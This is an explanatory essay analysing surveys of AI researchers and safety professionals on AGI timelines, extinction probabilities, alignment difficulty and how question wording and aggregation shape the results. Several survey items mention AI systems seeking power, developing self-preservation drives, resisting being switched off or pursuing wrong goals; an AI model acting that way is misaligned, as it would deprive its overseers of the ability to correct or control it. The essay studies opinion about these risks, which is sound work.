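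An experiment could resolve much of this puzzle by asking one random group about all occupations without warm-up questions, and by giving all respondents the same assumption about disruption. AI Impacts has instead kept the questions almost identical between rounds to measure trends, which is reasonable but has left the puzzle unresolved since 2016.

The trends are probably more trustworthy than the dates, since a bias that affects both rounds partly cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (every task) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (all occupations). The venues added in 2023 don't explain this, because researchers from the two original conferences gave dates much like everyone else's that year. The two shifts look more alike as proportions. In both rounds, full automation of labor was just under four times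 as far away as high-level machine intelligence (142 years against 38, then 93 against 24). In 2016 it was less than three times as far away.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The organisers also varied the question format. They asked half of the respondents in how many years the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions). They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-year questions). For high-level machine intelligence, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in the first survey that the organisers kept for consistency. Each respondent had the same format throughout.

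These are the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

The typical researcher gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2043, then 20 years away, when the question fixed the probability and asked for the year. The estimate was 30% when the question fixed the year and asked for the probability. The typical researcher gave a 2% chance that machines could take over all occupations by the same date.

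Fixed-year questions produced later dates than fixed-probability questions in all three rounds. In 2023, the group's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the fixed-year format and 17 years away in the fixed-probability format. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Single occupations show the same pattern. For retail salespeople, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

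Nobody seems to have established why this happens. Part of the reason may be that asking when the chance will reach 90% presupposes that it will. Respondents who disagreed could type "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% date of full automation of labor was about a million years, so at most 1% of respondents can have typed "never". When Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as a box to tick, about one in six respondents chose it at the 90% mark. The comparison is rough because they asked different people about a less demanding kind of machine, but people who would tick "never" if they saw it may otherwise write down a distant year. The fixed-year format makes doubt easier to express, and at least 15% of the respondents given that format put the chance that all occupations would be automatable within 50 years at 0%.

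### The same contrast for subjective experience

A survey on a different subject offers a second test. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will exist that can experience the world from a point of view, for example by seeing things or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They also gave some people fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

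| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system already exists | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 people in the sample, an effect as large as the one in the AI Impacts survey would probably have shown up. So fixed dates don't always make people expect things later.

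The formats do produce different answers at the high end, which a comparison of 50% dates can't detect. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%, while those who gave years put it at 90%. The public's answers differ more, with a 60% chance by 2100 in one format and a 90% chance by 2075 in the other.

The likely cause is again that people in the fixed-probability version could not answer "never". In a separate question, the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems will never have subjective experience. For anyone who believes that, the chance never reaches 90%, but the form still required a year. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

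It's less clear why the middle of the distribution moved in one survey and not the other. The fixed dates in the 2024 survey extended 76 years ahead, compared with 40 or 50 in the AI Impacts survey. This difference could have affected the answers if people took the range of dates as a hint about what is reasonable, but neither team tested this.

### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the group's date of 2047 from individual answers, using more than a simple count. They first dropped unusable answers, such as those in which an event became less likely over time. Some people had given probabilities for three dates that added up to 100%, apparently thinking that they had to.

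Next, they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This gives a smooth curve that starts at 0% in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%, often with a long tail of late dates. They could read off any respondent's probability for any year from these curves, which let them combine the two answer formats. They then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The group's date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

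As a hypothetical example of the averaging, suppose that in 2023 Clara gives 2035 as her 50% date and David gives 2120. For simplicity, suppose also that each thinks the chance is the same every year until the event happens, which is a special case of the gamma distribution. Clara's 50% date is 12 years away, so her probability that the event has happened after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/12). David's is 97 years away, so his probability is 1 − 2^(−t/97).

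| Year | Clara | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 2052 | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| 2077 | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| 2120 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average curve crosses 50% in 2052. The median of Clara's and David's 50% dates is the midpoint, about 2077, which is 25 years later. Both summaries are valid. The average curve gives the expected probability from a randomly chosen respondent, and it reaches 50% in 2052 because Clara's high probability offsets David's low one. The median date describes a respondent in the middle, though there is no such respondent in a group of two.

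David has more influence at the high end. Clara's curve reaches 80% in 2051, but the average doesn't reach that level until about 2151, because David's curve has to rise too. If he had said "never", the average would never have passed 50%.

The published date of 2047 comes from an average curve of this kind. People often call it a median, as Sarma and colleagues do in their review. It is the median of the combined distribution, not the date given by the median respondent. The distinction matters even more for the 10% dates, because an average curve can reach 10% when every respondent sees a small chance or when a tenth of them are certain and the rest see no chance.

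### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, Adamczewski examined which of these choices affect the results. He replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves, took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year where earlier analyses took the mean, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, and showed how widely individual respondents differ.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
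|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for the 50% date for all occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

The choice of curve mattered least, which is surprising because some of the gamma curves fit badly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points, and the original fitting method tended to match two of them closely and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Using his own curves, which pass through every point exactly, hardly changes the group's results, perhaps because most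 of the original fits were acceptable.

Taking the median matters much more at the two ends than in the middle. It lowers the probability of automation by early dates and raises it by late dates, so the group appears more certain about the timing. In the 80% column, the pooled analysis reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate ones. Mixing two sets of answers could not produce that result by itself, so the median must be responsible. People who think automation is centuries away have little effect on the median, but they delay the date at which the mean reaches 80%, as in the average of Clara and David.

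Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and the case for it is not obvious. Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, since extreme doubt barely changes the result. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person becomes ten times more doubtful and says 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% in this example. But many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the group's figure to the same extreme. The method is unusable here unless somebody decides how far to trim these answers, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

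Pooling tasks and occupations accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski defends pooling because readers will remember only one number, and they currently choose the earlier one. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported the date for all tasks or the date for all occupations. Six gave only the task date, and one gave both. He also points out that the original analysis already pools the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differ considerably too.

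The complaint about selective citation is fair, even though seven papers are a small sample. Pooling the answers into a single date, 2073, is a more doubtful remedy. That date doesn't answer any question the respondents were asked, and it depends on giving the two wordings equal weight, which Adamczewski did by resampling the smaller set of answers about occupations. If the warm-up questions pushed those answers too late, the pooled date is also too late, though by less. Giving both dates with their definitions takes one more sentence and keeps the difference between them visible.

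His most useful change is to show the spread between respondents. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the average curve, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the average and shrinks as the sample grows. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For automation by 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the different wordings, so it overstates how much researchers disagree.

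For all occupations, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average passes 50% soon after 2100, although few respondents gave a probability near 50%.

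## What AI researchers say about outcomes under three ways of asking

Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents how advanced AI will turn out for humanity. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Eight months later, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3.4% named existential risk. Field (2025) reports a smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

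These results measure different things, so they need not conflict. The same researcher could give extinction a 10% chance, name misinformation as their main worry, and agree with both of Field's statements.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly everyone who took the survey by Grace and colleagues answered two questions about catastrophe. One told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

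| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three other questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period they mentioned.

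| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The range of 38% to 51% covers all four questions. The 38% is the share who put at least 10% on "extremely bad" when dividing up their 100%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the second table as people who gave *more* than 10%. That can't be right, because the median answer about loss of control was 10%, so at most half could have given more than that, and the share for that question is 51%.

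The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. At least half of the people asked about future AI advances in general gave 5% or less. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the top half must have averaged at least 27%.

The answers also break a basic rule of probability. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. But the question about losing control produced a median twice as high and a mean three percentage points higher. The questions were assigned at random, so the difference in wording is the likely cause. People may find a catastrophe easier to believe in when the question includes a cause.

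The five-way question produced an inconsistency in the other direction. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and the question excludes futures in which high-level machine intelligence never arrives. Both features should make the probability higher than in the other questions, but the mean was only 9%. Catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence could explain the gap only if they were a large part of the risk. The format is a better explanation, because respondents dividing 100% among five outcomes see four alternatives to extinction that the extinction question doesn't list.

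The choice of question changes the mean by a factor of about two. This effect is large, but small compared with the differences between respondents, some of whom gave 0% and others more than 50%.

It's also unclear how much of the probability is for extinction itself. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore makes a stronger claim than the question supports.

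Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents did not become more pessimistic even though their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years, but it was 2% when another team gave the same five outcomes to 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, according to Grace and colleagues.

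### Whether the questions exaggerate the danger

Several researchers objected to these questions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. He also objected to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted.

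Dietterich is right that researchers disagree about this. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. But the assumption can't explain the high extinction figures, because the three extinction questions didn't include it. It was part of the five-way question, which produced the lowest figures.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen or what the AI could do. This makes the answers hard to interpret, since two people who both write 5% may be thinking of different events. The vagueness did not necessarily raise the answers, though, because the one version that mentioned a mechanism, broadly described as human inability to control AI, got higher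 answers than the vaguer ones.

The best evidence against the charge of bias is that concern about extremely bad outcomes extends beyond people who expect the worst from AI. In the five-way question, which offered as many good outcomes as bad ones, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

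However, a question can also influence optimists. When a survey asks for the probability of human extinction, a researcher with no settled view may write 5% because 0% seems overconfident. Using several wordings doesn't rule this out. Grace and colleagues varied the cause, the period and the format, but every version mentioned extinction. Their comparisons therefore measure the effect of those details but not the effect of mentioning extinction.

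Another worry is that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, because they are unused to expressing tiny probabilities. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers stood for tiny numbers too. This argument is convincing about rounding, but less so if respondents had no number in mind before they saw the question and 5% felt like a suitable way to write "unlikely".

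Critics also questioned who had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. It is unknown how the ethics researchers would have answered. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Highly cited authors were under-represented, but this made little difference to the results. According to AI Impacts, 59% of authors with more than 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lowest, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

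People who already worry about AI risk might also have been more likely to reply. To check this, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, so the headline figure can't be due to respondents who were already worried. But 5% could also be what people write when they have no developed view. If so, a larger or more representative sample would produce the same median, and we still wouldn't learn much about the danger from it.

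Some critics attributed the survey's emphasis to its funders. AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has grown more concerned that AI threatens humanity's survival. Grace answers that she has written at length about the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' views are more varied than people think. The funding is a good reason to examine the survey's questions carefully, but they are public, so anyone can judge them directly.

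Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering, and Grace largely agrees. She describes the answers as rough estimates that are probably unreliable in detail. She still finds them useful because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey refutes that claim, and would even if the true median were 1% or 2%.

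### How researchers rate the alignment problem

Respondents to the same survey answered three questions about alignment after reading a short passage by Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a very capable system would pursue the objective people gave it, and that this objective may leave out things they care about. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he writes, comparing this to the story of King Midas.

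| Question | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Does this argument point at an important problem? (1,322 people) | Not a real problem 5%, not important 9%, moderately important 32%, very important 41%, among the most important in the field 13% |
| How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? (1,274 people) | Much easier 3%, easier 10%, as hard 30%, harder 36%, much harder 21% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? (1,321 people) | Much less 8%, less 22%, as valuable 39%, more 22%, much more 9% |

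Most respondents thought the problem was at least very important and harder than others in AI, but they split almost evenly on whether it was more or less valuable to work on now. The survey had no question about their reasons. Some may have thought it was too early to study the problem, since the group expected high-level machine intelligence only around 2047. Others may have thought the problem was so hard that extra work would achieve little, or that other problems were just as important.

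None of this gives a probability that researchers will solve alignment. Someone who calls alignment harder than other problems in AI might still expect a solution within ten years, because many of those other problems have turned out to be solvable. Agreement is also probably too high, because respondents read a well-known advocate's argument without a counterargument.

Each round used the same passage, so the changes over time are easier to trust. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than respondents in 2016 did. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The survey defined this research broadly, and its examples included making models easier to interpret, so respondents may have wanted more of it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

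The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits, most of them related to safety or trust, and asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each one in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. This is perhaps the most reassuring result in the survey, because power-seeking is central to a prominent argument for why AI might cause extinction. But respondents were divided on it, and a single power-seeking system might be enough to do great harm.

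Another question, about a much closer date, asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its own decision-making in a way people can understand. About 61% of respondents put the chance below 40%. This is close to an alignment milestone, because people could use such explanations to find out whether a system is pursuing the goals they gave it. It is also one of the few forecasts in the survey that can soon be checked, though that would require an independent way to compare the explanations with what happens inside the model.

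### The one thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that it hides the uncertainty and diversity within the field. In their own survey, they had respondents choose from lists of possible risks and benefits, and agree or disagree with statements. They also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

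In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a large online archive to take a survey. They offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The researchers analysed 4,260 completed responses, or 4% of the people invited. These respondents came from 92 countries, and about three quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

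Of these people, 3,718 answered the question about their main worry. The team first tried software that sorts text into topics but found the results unhelpful, so they coded the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 provisional categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and applied them to the rest, giving each answer up to three categories. The table shows some of the categories, including all those closest to loss of control.

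| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that Karanam did most of the coding and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%, so they would rank ahead of malicious use if the team had treated them as a single worry about advanced AI getting out of hand. The true combined share is probably a little lower, because some answers fell into more than one category and not everyone who mentioned safety or advanced AI had loss of control in mind. But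 the team could also have merged malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together appeared in almost 25% of answers. Under any reasonable grouping, more researchers worry most about how people will use AI than about what it will do by itself.

The AI Impacts questions also combine outcomes that the UCL team separated. Someone who wrote about the gradual disempowerment of humans would probably count it as a catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey, but the UCL team put such answers in a separate category.

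Even so, the 3.4% doesn't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely. Suppose a researcher, Elena, thinks misinformation has a 90% chance of badly damaging elections in her country within ten years, and AI has a 5% chance of ever causing human extinction. Asked for the one thing that worries her most, she may well write "misinformation", because it's more likely and closer, and she can already see it happening. If every researcher shared Elena's views and answered as she did, nobody would name extinction, though its median probability would be 5%. Now suppose another researcher, Frank, gives extinction only a 1% chance but names it because nothing else would be as bad. If every researcher answered as Frank did, they would all name extinction, even though the median would be only 1%.

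The AI Impacts survey contains direct evidence that many researchers are like Elena. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, behind inequality and bias. The same sample gave median probabilities of 5% and 10% for extinction. The two surveys therefore have fairly similar results on what concerns researchers most, and differ mainly in the conclusion drawn from them.

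In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. This fits the UCL finding that more respondents worried about hype and poor public understanding than about existential risk. A researcher can think most public fears are confused and still give catastrophe a 5% chance for other reasons.

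O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they say that the AI Impacts survey sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among researchers and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. The survey found a very wide spread of opinion, and its list of eleven scenarios included everyday harms and a space to add others. They also conclude from their own results that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and not as potential superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the 51% of their respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those respondents could expect AGI and still worry more about fraud or job losses this year.

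Beliefs about AGI affected what people wrote. Even among those who thought AGI was inevitable, only about 5% put existential risk or alignment first, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The UCL result is probably the better guide to what researchers will talk about or work on without prompting. It is much less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster. People rarely name unlikely disasters as their main worry, which tells us little about how likely they think those disasters are or how much they would give up to prevent them.

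### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field surveyed researchers to find out why they disagree so much about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field did the work. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

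Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These were some of the results:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
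| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field found that some of these opinions tended to go together. People who expected AIs to be tools without their own goals were also more likely to think that developers can always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" view.

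These clusters of opinions don't necessarily correspond to two separate groups of people. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread along a line from one view to the other, with most of them somewhere in the middle. The average scores for the statements about tools and about overstated risks were both close to 3, the neutral point, which is consistent with either a field split into two camps or one in which most people are unsure.

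The survey also measured how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure that Field's summary wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. More respondents, 47%, knew the idea of alignment well or fairly well.

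People who knew these ideas were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of everyone else. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The 15% figure is also based on only about 25 respondents.

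Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, and that learning about it might change their minds. That may be true, but the correlation doesn't show it. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. Something else, such as a job in AI safety, could also lead to both the reading and the worry.

A rough calculation suggests that jobs could explain much of the result. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements. They disagreed far more strongly than the others that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 compared with about 3.3. If they make up 8% of the sample and their familiarity with instrumental convergence is 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, these seven people would by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.16,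 even if familiarity made no difference to what anyone else believed. Field doesn't report the gap in familiarity, but 1.5 standard deviations seems plausible for people who work on the subject.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning, including technical topics such as Markov random fields. If Field is right that scepticism comes from ignorance of AI safety, then by the same reasoning concern comes from ignorance of machine learning. It's more likely that in both cases people learn the vocabulary of the field they have chosen to work in.

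Field also ran a small experiment to test whether learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read, then asked for their opinions again. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment, warned about advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

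This is weak evidence against the idea that information changes minds. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could detect only large effects. Reading a few pages is also very different from learning a field. A better test would teach the main arguments for and against catastrophic risk to a random half of a large group of sceptics, then ask the whole group for probabilities several months later.

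Larger surveys can't settle the question either unless they include such an experiment. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of extinction that were similar to or somewhat higher than those given by people who hadn't. This is the same pattern in a much bigger sample, with the same possible explanations.

### Support for slowing down

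Researchers' views on the pace of AI development are another way to judge how seriously they take the risks. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 survey respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% somewhat or much faster.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have moved since 2023, but the two figures don't establish a trend unless the surveys asked similar people similar questions. A researcher could want slower progress in general without supporting a halt to the most advanced work, or the reverse. People can also favour slowing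 down for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as jobs or misinformation, so the new figure can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Field had interviewed 25 AI researchers about AI systems that improve themselves, so this worry was likely to come up. The worry didn't have its own category in the UCL survey's open question, where people could choose any subject.

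In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They support having the option to slow down but don't commit to slowing down now. Because the signatories chose themselves, we can't infer from their number what share of their colleagues agree.

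## Surveys of AI safety researchers and national security professionals

When AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, the medians were 5% or 10%. People who work professionally on AI risk have given medians of 20% to 30% for roughly comparable disasters. Their higher estimates could reflect knowledge gained from thinking about the subject for longer, or selection, since many of them chose the work because they already believed the danger was large.

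### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are known for their pessimism about alignment. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university institutes passed the survey to colleagues. He received 44 replies, a response rate of 38%.

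Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, but each gave a different cause.

| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

To answer the first question, respondents had to imagine a world that makes a huge effort on safety, such as Bensinger's example of ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrives. A bad outcome counts as the result of too little research only if such an effort would have prevented it. One respondent, who answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, said that developers might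 ignore a solution or apply it badly, that those who used it might lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. In all of these cases, AI fails to do what its deployers intended, and more research would not have helped.

If misaligned AI were the only danger that safety research could prevent, dividing a person's first answer by their second would give the chance that the imagined effort succeeds where humanity would otherwise fail. That chance is 22% for the first of these respondents and 39% for the second. For another respondent, who answered 10% and 5%, the division gives an impossible 200%. This respondent reasoned that an enormous research programme might also prevent failures of coordination, such as nuclear war, that can happen without misaligned AI.

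The second question also had problems. A respondent who answered 50% pointed out that the wording arguably covers a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since AI would then not be giving people what they want. On a narrower reading, this person's answer was about 15%. People also disagreed about what "drastically" meant. Bensinger was willing to count the loss of a tenth of the future's value, while others in the discussion thought most of the value would have to be lost.

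The sample was small enough for one employer's staff to affect the result. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80% on the second question, compared with 21% for those who said they worked at OpenAI. Excluding the MIRI respondents lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question in his survey. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents he could check (58%) did so.

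Another survey from about the same time shows how unstable these figures are. Some of its 75 respondents came from the same organisations, and it asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI by any route, including deliberate misuse. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, lower than the answers to Bensinger's second question, even though that question covered a narrower event.

MIRI staff made up a smaller share of that sample, but this probably explains less than a third of the gap between the means, since removing them from Bensinger's survey closes only five of the seventeen points. The response format may also have mattered. Bensinger's respondents wrote in a number, while the other survey's respondents chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal. "Existential catastrophe" may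 also sound worse than "drastically less" value, even to people who know that the two are meant to be nearly equivalent. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two versions, as they were for AI Impacts' extinction questions, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

### The Summit on Existential Security

The 59 safety leaders whose median AGI date was 2033 attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. They answered the organisers' survey in February, before the event. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

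The question doesn't mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate for all causes. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, given the event, but one thought full extinction would be hard to cause and got most of their probability from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Attendees had more trouble with the term "disempowerment." One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as we know them are gone. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over control to successors who share many of their values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our time today. A high answer to this question could therefore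 come from someone who expects nearly everyone to die or from someone who expects people to live comfortably under AI control.

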